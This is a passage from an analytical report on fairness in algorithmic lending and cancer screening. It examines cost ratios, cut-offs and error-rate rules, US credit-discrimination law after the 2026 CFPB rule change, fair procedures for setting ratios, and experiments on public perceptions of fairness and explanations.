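The 18% figure covers default on any account. Hardt and colleagues say the chance of defaulting on a new loan was about 2% at the same score. They say they used the higher figure because it better illustrates the differences between the rules. But a lender loses money only on its own loans. A cut-off of 2% implies a cost ratio of 49, more than ten times the ratio in the case study. If a default on a loan of 10,000 costs the lender 6,000, that ratio means the lender earns about 120 from each borrower who repays.

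The definition of default also affects who counts as wrongly refused. Of 100 people with a score of 620, about 18 will default on some account but only about 2 on the new loan. The other 16 would have repaid this lender, yet the case study counts refusing them as correct. If people in one group more often fall behind on an old debt while keeping up with a new one, a lender could equalise wrongful refusals as the study defines them and still refuse more of the people in that group who would have repaid it.

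Hardt and colleagues also prove that a lender cannot tell from error rates alone why groups differ. In one scenario, a model adjusts people's scores using a marker of group membership, such as the language they speak at home. In another, repayment depends only on income, and one group earns less. The outcomes, scores and group memberships can be statistically identical in both. Equalising both error rates stops the model from profiling people by group in the first scenario, but in the second it gives people with the same income different scores because of their group. A lender therefore needs to know how its model works before it can tell which effect equalising the error rates will have.

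### The price of equalising both rates

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, argue that lenders should equalise both error rates because both errors hurt applicants. Unlike Wu, Blume and Yeung, they think a default can hurt the applicant more than a wrongful refusal. The harm to applicants is a good reason to count both errors, which a cost ratio already does, but it doesn't show that either rate should be the same in every group.

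Eight fairness methods were tested on seven sets of credit records, ranging from 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. The tests compared people under 25 with older people. The table shows four of the methods, with average changes from a model trained without any fairness rule.

| Method | What it does | Profit | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Penalises the model during training if its predictions depend on group | −4% | 9% smaller |
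| Reweighing | Resamples the training data to weaken the link between group and repayment | −23% | 61% smaller |
| Reject option classification | Changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group | −31% | 75% smaller |
| Equalised odds processor | Sets cut-offs by Hardt and colleagues' method | −60% | 11% larger |

Equalised odds cost far more in Kozodoi and colleagues' study than in the 2003 case study and did not narrow the gap. One difference is that Hardt and colleagues assumed the lender knew exactly how scores and defaults were distributed in each group. Kozodoi and colleagues had to estimate this from one set of applicants and then apply the cut-offs to others.

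In the best results on each dataset, a lender could bring the gap below 0.2 at an average cost of 4.91% of its profit, but eliminating the gap cost more than 35%. These results were picked after seeing how every model performed on the test data, so a lender that had to choose a model in advance would probably do worse.

A gap of 0.2 is also large. Their measure averages the gaps in the two error rates. A lender would score 0.2 if it refused 30% of creditworthy young people and 10% of creditworthy older people, and its approval rate for defaulters was also 20 percentage points lower among the young. Wu, Blume and Yeung suggest tolerating a gap of at most 5 points.

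The measure can also be zero when error rates are unequal. Suppose a lender makes both mistakes 30% of the time with young applicants and 10% of the time with older ones. One 20-point gap counts as extra strictness towards the young and the other as extra leniency, so they cancel out. In effect, the measure compares how readily the lender approves each group, which helps explain its 0.95 correlation with the gap in approval rates. Kozodoi and colleagues took this correlation to mean that lenders need to track only one of the two measures.

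Their profit figures describe an unusually lenient lender. Under their assumptions, the lender loses an average of 27.5% of the loan on a default and earns 26.6% on a repaid loan, so the cost ratio is about 1. Their formula then mistakenly counts the profit lost through a wrongful refusal twice, which lowers the ratio to about 0.5 and raises the cut-off to a default risk of about 66%. A lender with a ratio of 5 would refuse many more people, so closing the gap could cost it much more or much less than 4.91%.

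### When equal rates hide a change of cut-off

A lender can also make groups more equal by refusing far more people in all of them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) trained models on 100,000 loans from the platform Lending Club, divided borrowers into four groups by income, and used a standard software tool to choose a separate cut-off for each.

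Setting the tool to equalise error rates barely changed the gap, which went from 5.3 to 4.9 points for one model and from 3.8 to 4.7 for another. The first model had originally predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter as for the richest, although the poorest quarter defaulted only 1.4 times as often. Setting the tool to equalise the share of people flagged reduced the ratio of predictions to 0.97, but the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter. That was up from less than 4% overall, and about twice the 20% of borrowers who had defaulted.

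Much of that increase probably comes from a change in the cost ratio. The original model flagged people whose risk was above 50%, which implies a ratio of 1. The tool chooses cut-offs that maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defaulters it flags and the share of repayers it clears. When 20% of borrowers default, one missed defaulter lowers that average as much as four wrongful flags do. The tool therefore used a ratio of 4, which puts the cut-off at 20% before any fairness rule applies. Narla acknowledges that the comparison changed the objective and the fairness rule together, and did not test their effects separately.

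The original model's small gaps were also partly a result of its high cut-off. If a lender refuses fewer than 4% of applicants, refusal rates in two large groups can't be many percentage points apart, even if one group faces nearly three times the risk of refusal. The data also cover only people who had already received loans, so they include no information about the applicants Lending Club turned away.

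For one model, trying to equalise error rates between types of business increased the gap from 7.3 to 17.7 points in a dataset of 15,845 agricultural loans backed by the US government. Narla recommends measuring the original gap first, because the tool usually helped where the gap in flag rates was large and often did harm where it was small. All the small gaps in the study came from the two lending datasets, so this advice matters most to lenders.

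### When borrowers come back for another loan

A loan affects the borrower's credit record, and so their chances of getting another loan. In a 2018 model by Liu and colleagues, repaying a loan raises a person's score, defaulting lowers it by twice as much, and being refused leaves it unchanged. If the gain is 75 points and the loss is 150, a loan raises someone's score on average only if their risk of default is below 75/(75 + 150), or one third. The usual cut-off formula gives the same result with a ratio of 2, because in credit-score points a default is twice as bad as missing out on a loan that would have been repaid.

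In a simple example, a group has 100 applicants at each of four levels of risk. The lender earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 5 on each default, so it would approve only the safest 100 if it didn't have to equalise an error rate.

| Highest risk approved | Creditworthy people approved | Average change in score, whole group | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | +13 | +40 |
| 25% | 61% | +18 | −10 |
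| 40% | 83% | +14 | −150 |
| 55% | 100% | +2 | −380 |

If the lender approves 61% of creditworthy people in the better-off group, matching that rate in the worse-off group helps the worse-off group. If it approves nearly all of them, matching the rate means lending to so many people who default that the worse-off group ends up with lower credit scores than if the lender had maximised its profit. Under equal opportunity, the target for the worse-off group depends on the approval rate in the better-off group, so a lender can keep increasing loans well past the point where they stop helping.

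Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo use similar dynamics in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) to ask whether being fairer can eventually also benefit the lender. In their model, a lender chooses a cut-off for each of two groups by weighing its own losses against unfairness. It makes one round of loans, everyone's score changes, and it applies the same cut-offs again.

They prove that a lender can give fairness less weight than would serve its own interests. The result requires two conditions. First, unfairness must mean the harm to the worse-off group, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Second, approving someone from that group at the lender's break-even point must leave them, on average, less costly to the lender as a customer than refusing them would. Some greater weight on fairness then makes either the lender or the worse-off group better off after the scores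 change, without hurting the other.

Suppose again that the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. On average, it breaks even on an applicant whose risk of default is one sixth. That applicant repays five times out of six. If their risk then falls to 8%, the next loan earns 0.92 − 0.08 × 5, or 0.52, on average. If they default, the lender refuses them next time and loses nothing more. The chance of a second loan therefore makes the first one worth about 0.43 to the lender, which is five sixths of 0.52.

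The proof needs more assumptions if unfairness means the gap between groups, because the lender can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated both versions with 500,000 applicants from the 2003 credit data, 88% of them white and 12% Black. When they penalised the gap in refusals, the lender raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight of around 0.4. Its losses on white customers outweighed its gains on Black customers, and it did best when it ignored fairness. This simulation is the more relevant one because Wu, Blume and Yeung's rule also targets a gap, although the simulation counted all refusals and not just wrongful ones.

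When the simulated lender instead tried to reduce refusals in the worse-off group, the best cut-off depended on how much repayment raised a borrower's score. A default always lowered it by 150 points. With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655.

| Score gain from repaying | Highest risk at which a loan raises scores on average | Smallest fairness weight worth choosing | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
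|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 20% | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 33% | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 50% | 0.27 | 550 |

The lender's gain has little to do with fairness. A white applicant at the break-even point is also worth more to the lender after repaying, so a lender that planned ahead would lower both groups' cut-offs without any fairness rule. In practice, the lender might not collect the gain, because a borrower whose score has improved can take the next loan from a rival. The model also assumes that people whose scores rise by 75 points become as likely to repay as others with the higher score.

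In the simulation, a refusal lowers a person's score by 50 points, although in the paper's own lending example it leaves the score unchanged. This makes approval look better for the borrower. If repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150, approval leaves people with higher scores on average than refusal does as long as their default risk is below 56%. If refusal has no effect on scores, that threshold is 33%.

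Error rates can improve because borrowers are worse off. In another simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that scores fall by 150 points after a default and never rise. As the lender approved riskier Black applicants, more of them defaulted and their scores fell. The lender could then refuse them correctly, so its measured accuracy improved, although it gained no profit and the borrowers had become less creditworthy. A wrongful-refusal rate can improve for the same reason, since someone whose finances deteriorate after a refusal may no longer count as creditworthy the next time they apply.

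### Which rules US law allows

Of the five rules in the 2003 case study, only the race-blind rule uses the same cut-off for every race. The other four, including maximum profit, can give two applicants with the same score different answers because of their race. This is unequal treatment, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, among other characteristics. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary of new federal rules, describes unequal treatment as still fully prohibited.

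A race-blind lender may still refuse creditworthy people more often in some groups than in others. Until this year, the regulation that implements the Act treated that as a possible violation under the effects test, also called disparate impact. A neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way. A lender could cite its cost ratio as evidence of that need, but it also had a reason to look for alternatives.

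The test set no numerical limit. Narla points out that the "80% rule", which compares groups' approval rates, is an employment guideline that the Act does not adopt, although Kozodoi and colleagues attribute it to credit law.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from its regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Under the revised regulation, the Act does not cover neutral practices with unequal effects unless a lender intentionally uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

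Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought one in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The main legal question is what Congress meant by discrimination "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. The CFPB argues that the Act's wording does not cover unequal effects. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that represents the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the Act on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already read similar words to cover unequal effects. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept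 the CFPB's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

Other laws still cover unequal effects. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages and other loans secured on a home, covers them. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, protection depends on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with unequal effects may be illegal there.

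The next table applies these laws to different ways of using a cost ratio.

| Rule | Likely position |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone, based on the lender's own ratio | Allowed under the new federal regulation, but open to challenge over home loans and in some states if its effects are unequal |
| One cut-off for everyone, based on a ratio that includes borrowers' losses | The same |
| A ratio that varies with the size or price of the loan | The same, if the lender applies it to everyone alike |
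| A ratio that varies with income | Probably the same, unless the lender uses income as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic |
| Separate cut-offs by race or sex | Prohibited, whichever error rate they equalise |

Special-purpose credit programmes are an exception to the ban on using race or sex. The Act allows them to help disadvantaged groups, but since July for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The requirements for non-profit programmes have not changed.

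The ban on intentional stand-ins could also affect how lenders train their models. It covers criteria designed to advantage people because of a protected characteristic, as well as those designed to disadvantage them. A New York lender that looks for a model with smaller racial gaps to comply with state law might therefore have to show that the new model does not break the federal rule. Kozodoi and colleagues' prejudice remover could raise this problem because it uses group membership during training, even if the finished model applies the same formula to everyone.

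A lender can avoid the problem by changing the ratio for everyone. Take the two groups of 1,000 used earlier to compare error rates, and the 10,000 loan for which the lender's ratio was 6 and the combined ratio for lender and borrower was 2.7.

| Cut-off for everyone | Creditworthy people refused, group A | Creditworthy people refused, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (lender's ratio) | 13% | 32% | 19 points |
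| 27% (combined ratio) | 4% | 12% | 8 points |

The higher cut-off more than halves the gap without using group membership. 300 more people get loans, each with a 20% risk of default, and two-thirds of them are in group B. These borrowers gain 360,000 in total but the lender loses 120,000, so a lender that answers only to its shareholders has no reason to make the change. Creditworthy people in group B are still almost three times as likely to be refused as those in group A, so the lender would fail a test based on ratios.

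## Who should set the cost ratio, and how should it be justified?

A lender that answers only to its shareholders will set its cut-off based on its own losses, even if a higher cut-off would do more good than harm. Anyone else who sets the cut-off has to decide how to weigh one person's loss against another's. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* proposes ratios for cancer and credit cards in a few sentences, but doesn't say who should choose them in practice.

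Every cut-off implies a cost ratio, so a clinic or bank that uses one has chosen a ratio even if it never states it. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook tried to stop such value judgements from being "implied and obscured in technical choices". The team lists the costs and benefits for each group, chooses openly how to trade them off, and then checks whether the system makes that trade-off. Engineers can do the checking, but the people who set policy should choose the trade-off, with advice from experts and those affected.

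A stated cost ratio can be checked against the outcomes of people right at the cut-off. If a lender says a default is 6 times as costly as a wrongful refusal, about 14% of the applicants it only just approves should default. If only 5% of them do, the ratio it is actually using is 19. If the figure is 14% in one group and 5% in another, the lender is holding the second group to a much stricter standard, whether or not anyone intended it.

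### Reasons that both sides could accept

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, calls a decision-maker accountable if it owes the people affected a justification and may face a penalty if they find it inadequate. A bank, for example, would have to defend its error rates and the threshold at which it refuses loans. But the bank and the applicant may disagree about what counts as a good reason. The justification is only a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, someone with unusual views could object to even the most accurate and responsible system.

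Binns's solution is public reason, the idea from political philosophy that rules binding everyone must rest on principles all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. A bank can expect an applicant to accept that it must cover its losses, but it would have more trouble persuading her that her own losses don't matter. Binns thinks elected governments may rightly face stricter standards than private companies, so a bank may have more freedom to prioritise its own losses than a public screening programme has to prioritise its budget.

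Public reason rules out some justifications for a cost ratio, but it doesn't determine what the ratio should be. Reasonable people could accept that a missed cancer is as bad as 18 false alarms, or as bad as 35. They need a way to settle on a figure while they still disagree.

### A fair procedure when people disagree

Health services have the same problem when they decide which treatments to pay for. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argues that people who can't agree on principles for rationing may still agree on a fair process. Badano (2018) explains in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* that one question Daniels considers unsettled is when large benefits to a few people should be outweighed. A cost ratio is a numerical answer to such a question, since it weighs one woman's missed cancer against many women's false alarms.

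Daniels and Sabin (2008), in an update of the same name, set out four conditions for a fair process. They report that health systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden apply the framework, and that it helped shape how NICE considers social values. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, adapts the conditions to algorithms. The table applies them to England's threshold for urgent cancer referral and to the lender with a ratio of 6.

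| Condition | Referring patients at a 3% risk of cancer | Refusing applicants at a 14% risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Tell the public that 97 of every 100 people referred at the cut-off do not have cancer, and why that is acceptable | Tell the public that 86 of every 100 people refused at the cut-off would have repaid, and why that is acceptable |
| Relevance | Give reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant, such as survival, distress and the cost of tests | Give reasons of the same kind, such as losses to the lender and to borrowers |
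| Revision and appeal | Hear challenges, and reconsider the cut-off when tests or treatments improve | Hear challenges, and reconsider the cut-off when prices or recoveries change |
| Enforcement | A public body checks that the health service does all this | A regulator checks that the lender does |

The first row uses plain sentences because Wong would treat an algorithm as illegitimate if the company behind it couldn't explain its consequences in ordinary language. Few patients would learn much from hearing that the ratio is 32. Pamuk warns in *Beyond Transparency* that transparency can leave the public dependent on experts.

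NICE only partly meets the publicity condition. It says the committee chose the 3% threshold pragmatically and by consensus, but it does not explain why the committee preferred the implied cost ratio of 32 over a ratio of 49 (a 2% threshold) or 24 (a 4% threshold).

Wong favours Badano's stricter version of the relevance condition. Decision-makers should look for the option that is "most acceptable to people to whom the choice is least acceptable", and should not let the overall efficiency of society override the claims of vulnerable people. Taken literally, this would rule out any cost ratio. A woman whose cancer the clinic missed has a stronger complaint than any one woman who had a false alarm, so the clinic would have to recall everybody, however many false alarms that caused.

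The difficulty mostly disappears if women judge the cut-off before they are screened. Each woman then faces the risk of both a missed cancer and a false alarm, and can ask which cut-off gives her the best prospects. A loan applicant can weigh the risks to herself in the same way, but the lender or its other customers will bear part of the loss if she defaults, and she can't judge whether that is fair to them by looking only at her own prospects.

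### Patients, professionals, firms, regulators and citizens

The person affected has the best claim to choose the cost ratio when most of the harm from both errors would fall on them. This works well for biopsies, since a woman who fears cancer above all can have a biopsy at a 1% risk of cancer, while another can wait six months at a 3% risk.

Recall after a mammogram is harder to leave to individuals, because the radiologist reads the image without the woman present. She can decline a recall, but if she isn't recalled, she never learns that her risk was, say, 1%, even if she would have wanted more tests at that risk. The programme could ask women for their preferences in advance, though it would still have to limit how many tests other people pay for.

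A loan applicant cannot choose the lender's cut-off. In the earlier example of a 10,000 loan, the borrower's cut-off was 50%. At a 40% risk she would gain 400 on average, while the lender would lose 1,800. She can still decide not to apply, and if she has a fair idea of her own risk, this protects her from a loan that would harm her.

Professionals know more about the consequences of errors, but they disagree about how to weigh them. Herzog analysed the decisions of 28 emergency physicians and found ratios mostly between 16 and 45. Professionals may also leave out a harm. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), which drew on work with three clinicians and three patients, gives the example of two scores for tracking bowel disease in children that clinician researchers developed without patients. Patients whose disease counts as "mild"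 are often exhausted, and clinicians often ignore this. In lending, loan officers see the defaults on loans they approved but never see whether the people they refused would have repaid.

A lender knows its own costs better than anyone else, but it has little reason to count the borrower's. A company that sells an AI system to a clinic bears little of the harm from either error, so it has no special claim to set the clinic's ratio.

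A regulator can count the losses on both sides. In a publicly funded screening programme, the same health service can set the cut-off and pay for the extra tests. A financial regulator that ordered a lender to raise its cut-off from 14% to 27% would also have to decide whether shareholders, other borrowers or taxpayers should cover the lender's losses. For instance, the regulator could pay the lender 400 for each additional loan, which is the average loss on those loans.

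A citizens' panel could decide how much weight each side's losses deserve, if it has good evidence about how large those losses are. It would also need enough lay members for them to have some influence. Daniels describes a study of committees that decided on new medical technologies, in which the single lay member of a cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of a cancer committee.

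In screening, a public body with several lay members could set the recall cut-off and leave decisions about biopsies to each woman and her doctor. In lending, the lender should supply figures for its own losses, but a regulator or a panel has a better claim than the lender to decide how much borrowers' losses count.

### Working out a ratio from someone's choices

Whoever sets the ratio will probably struggle to name a number. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method that only requires a person to say which of two classifiers they prefer. Its main example is a doctor who diagnoses cancer and has never put a figure on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Each answer she gives rules out part of the range in which her ratio could lie.

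Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. Classifier X finds 60 cancers and causes 200 false alarms. Classifier Y finds 64, and the clinic varies how many false alarms Y causes. At the start, the doctor's cost ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 100.

| False alarms with Y | Extra false alarms per extra cancer found | Doctor prefers | Her ratio is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 10 | Y | 10 and 100 |
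| 328 | 32 | X | 10 and 32 |
| 272 | 18 | Y | 18 and 32 |
| 296 | 24 | X | 18 and 24 |

After four answers, her cut-off must be between 4% and about 5%. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method can use substantially fewer. Their algorithm is more elaborate than this example and still works when some answers are mistaken.

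The method needs a wide enough starting range. In the CT colonography experiment, which also asked people to choose between pairs of tests, more than a third of the patients accepted the largest number of false alarms on offer, so their ratios could have been far higher. The result also depends on who is asked, since the patients' median in that experiment was more than three times the professionals'.

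A more basic limit is that the doctor compares only total numbers of errors, regardless of which group they affect. Someone would have to ask her separately whether she wants equal missed-case rates across groups, as Menghani and colleagues do when they ask about gaps between groups.

### What people choose when researchers ask about fairness

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked people directly about gaps between groups. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about skin cancer and 100 for one about predicting crime. The instructions described the harm of both errors. In the cancer scenario, a false positive could lead to risky and expensive treatment, and a false negative could lower the patient's chance of survival.

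Each participant answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed ten people of different races and genders, their true outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. The participant picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. The researchers used each answer to choose the next question, so they could quickly find which of four fairness rules best matched that person's choices.

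The researchers had expected most people to favour equal accuracy in medicine and equal error rates in criminal justice. In both scenarios, participants' choices best matched demographic parity, which requires the algorithm to flag the same share of every group. This held even when the researchers explained the other rules and did the arithmetic for the participants.

Demographic parity can do a lot of harm in screening. In the two invented groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 10% and 20%, a clinic using a ratio of 10 flags 200 people in group A and 440 in group B. To flag 320 in each, it would have to add 120 people from group A whose risk is 5% and drop 120 people from group B whose risk is 20%. Total harm would rise by 198 units, 144 of them in group B, which has more disease.

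The experiment also can't show whether people share Wu, Blume and Yeung's view. If they did, they would want equal missed-case rates when misses are worse and equal wrongful-flag rates when wrongful flags are worse. The main comparison included the first of these rules but not the second.

*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies, with 200 and 1,800 participants, that asked Americans how to divide $50,000 in loans between two applicants with different repayment rates. People generally thought it fairest to divide the money in proportion to the repayment rates. If the rates were 70% and 40%, for example, the applicants would get about $31,800 and $18,200.

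The second study also gave the applicants' race. When the repayment rates were 70% and 40%, participants rated an equal split as fairer than giving all the money to the better applicant, but only if the better applicant was white. They were apparently more willing to help the weaker applicant when that applicant was Black, which Saxena and colleagues interpret as support for affirmative action.

Sharing out a fixed sum is quite different from setting a cut-off, though. These two applicants have default risks of 30% and 60%, so a lender with a 14% cut-off would refuse both, which participants could not do.

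Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave people much more time and freedom. They recruited 30 people without expertise in AI, showed them a model trained on the old German credit records, and spent nearly two hours with each. Participants decided which characteristics to protect, how to measure fairness for each one, and how much unfairness to tolerate. The analysis covers 26 participants, who made 128 choices of fairness measure.

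| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The result stays the same if only this characteristic changes | 31 |
| The participant's own definition | 28 |
| Equal wrongful-refusal rates (equal opportunity) | 20 |
| Both error rates equal (equalised odds) | 10 |
| Equal approval rates (demographic parity) | 0 |

Most of the other measures chosen compare similar applicants, or compare groups after allowing for legitimate differences such as loan size. Twenty participants used different measures for different characteristics. Their tolerances were strict, averaging 3.2% for equalised odds between foreign and other workers and 6% for the most popular measure when applied to age.

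Nobody in Luo and colleagues' study chose the rule that ranked first in the 2019 study. The two studies differ in so many ways, including the setting, the rules offered and the amount of explanation, that neither result shows what the public wants. Luo and colleagues' sample was also small and young. They left out four people who thought fairness meant judging everyone's ability to repay by the same criteria, because this view was about how the model should work, not its results. Those four were closer to supporting a single cut-off than anyone who chose from the list, so the study may understate support for one.

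None of the three studies measured how many errors of one kind people consider as bad as one error of the other kind. They therefore provide no evidence that people who think one error is worse also want that error to be equally common in every group.

### Can the public get the ratio wrong?

*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that surveys like these assume people are good judges of what is fair. The objection has less force when people describe harm to themselves. A patient who says that a false alarm would hardly bother her is giving evidence about her own life, even if she is mistaken. The objection has more force against an online worker who thinks clinics should recall equal shares of every group, because that is an opinion about what other people should put up with.

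Majorities may also give too little weight to harm that falls on a minority. In the invented population of 1,000 borrowers, 800 have a default risk of 5% or less and get loans whether the cut-off is 14% or 27%. Raising it from 14% to 27% would let in 100 people with a 20% risk, who would gain 1,200 each on average. To keep its profit unchanged, the lender would have to earn about 47 more on every repaid loan. If everyone voted in their own interest, the 800 would reject the change, even though the new borrowers would gain three times what the lender would lose without those extra earnings.

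Wong has a different objection to merely adding up preferences, which is that people don't exchange reasons and so can't learn from those the decision hurts. Discussion might persuade some of the 800, but it can't guarantee a fair result. Daniels and Sabin also require that a decision not be discriminatory, whatever procedure produced it, and this safeguard doesn't depend on persuasion.

Answers also change with the way researchers ask. In the CT colonography experiment, a third of the people who had been willing to accept any number of false alarms set a limit after seeing slides about the harms. Ten of Luo and colleagues' 26 participants changed their priorities during the session. Some of these changes are just learning, and a panel should be able to change its mind after hearing evidence. But it should publish its ratio together with the questions and information it received, and test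 whether presenting them differently would have led to a very different cut-off.

A published cost ratio is harder to exploit than the published details of a model. De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, concludes that only oversight bodies should normally have full access to an algorithm, which is more persuasive for the model's details than for its cost ratio. Binns mentions online lenders that track how fast applicants scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly. Applicants who knew this could imitate a safe borrower, but knowing that the cut-off is 14% wouldn't tell them how to look less risky.

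A clinic's ratio could also be used against it in court. A lawyer for a woman whose cancer the clinic missed might quote the number of false alarms it considered as bad as one missed cancer. Keeping the ratio secret would only partly protect the clinic, because an expert could estimate it from what happened to patients near the cut-off. The clinic would then have to defend a number it had never justified.

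## Does justifying the cost ratio make people trust the system?

Publishing a cost ratio lets critics check it and lawyers quote it. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung write that being able to justify the ratio also makes the public trust an algorithm's ethics and the fairness of its process, but they give no data for this. Elsewhere they reason that people trust an organisation more when it is open about its aims and methods, and they expect the public to view most adjustments for race with suspicion.

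The closest experiments gave people explanations other than a cost ratio. They show that explanations can increase trust, but people can also become more confident while getting worse at noticing a system's mistakes.

### What the cited studies measured

Just before making the claim, Wu, Blume and Yeung cite two studies as evidence that the balance between false negatives and false positives needs to be flexible. Neither study asked people about that balance or measured trust.

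One is a survey by Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. They asked 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners which values matter most in an AI system. The researchers left trust out of the 12 values they offered because they thought it too general and too close to transparency and accountability.

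When accuracy conflicted with fairness, participants in the survey tended to put accuracy first for a system that diagnoses disease and fairness first for one that decides on loans. But they did not say which kind of error they would rather accept. Most people in all three groups also put safety before transparency. Liberal-leaning participants favoured fairness over accuracy more often than conservative ones did, so a justification that appeals to fairness may persuade some people much more than others.

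The other study, *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016), comes closer to the claim. It asked 100 American crowdworkers whether it is fair to use each of nine pieces of information to predict if an offender will commit another crime. They then answered again assuming the information made predictions more accurate, and once more assuming it made Black people more likely than White people to get a high-risk rating.

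| Information used | Fair | Fair if predictions become more accurate | Fair if Black people get more high-risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

Twice as many workers accepted the use of race once it improved accuracy, so a good reason can evidently change people's minds. But most still rejected it, and learning about an unequal effect reduced support for every item in the table. An organisation that justifies its cost ratio honestly would have to disclose both accuracy gains and unequal effects.

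Justifying a system may also fail to win people's trust if the reasons conflict with what they already think is fair. The most accurate model that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues built was right 68% of the time, but only 12% of the workers considered all its inputs fair. A model that used only the number of earlier offences was right 63% of the time, and 95% of the workers accepted it.

### Do explanations raise trust?

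A better source for the claim is an experiment that Wu, Blume and Yeung cite only as an inspiration for their tolerance limit. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, told 397 people about a finance company that had refused an applicant a home loan. They randomly varied how much participants learned about the decision, then asked how well informed they felt and how trustworthy they found the system. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

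| What participants learned | Felt well informed | Found the system trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the company had refused the loan | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| Also that a computer had decided, and what information it used | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| Also which information mattered most | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| Also three changes that would each have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The fullest explanation raised the trust score by half a point, a sizeable effect of about half a standard deviation. Almost all of the increase came from people feeling better informed. With that feeling held constant, extra information slightly lowered trust. Just listing the information the system used made no significant difference to trust.

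The experiment measured trust, meaning what people feel about a system. Trustworthiness, or whether the system deserves that trust, depends on things like its error rates and cut-off. The same model made the decisions in every condition, and the explanations did not change these properties, so the system was no more trustworthy in the last row than in the first.

The participants were also judging a refusal given to a stranger, and their average age was under 26. Someone who has just lost the chance to buy a house may be harder to persuade.

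Nobody in the experiment saw a cost ratio or a risk cut-off. One participant who had learned which information mattered most still complained of "not enough information about what thresholds have to be met". Another, who had seen the fullest explanation, objected to the system using gender at all. An explanation can give people a reason to distrust a system they would otherwise have had no opinion about.

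*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier experiments, describes a 2019 study that found the same. Explanations made a system seem less fair when they helped people understand that it had divided something unevenly. A clinic could easily face this problem if it used one cost ratio for everyone, which in the invented population from earlier missed 20% of cases in one group and 8% in the other. Even if the ratio was right, many people would probably trust the clinic less after hearing those figures.

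### Can people spot a bad decision?

An explanation ought to help people object when a decision is wrong. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested this with 8,860 adults. The researchers showed each person five credit decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals, and paid them for each decision they correctly accepted or challenged.

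In one of these cases, the algorithm used false data about the applicant. In another, it refused someone with an income of £180,000 only because of a recent debt collection account. In the third, it ignored an income of £280,000. The table compares three of the four explanations in the experiment.

| | Data available to the algorithm | Data, and how the algorithm used it | The same, plus the exact rule |
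|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 36% | 31% |
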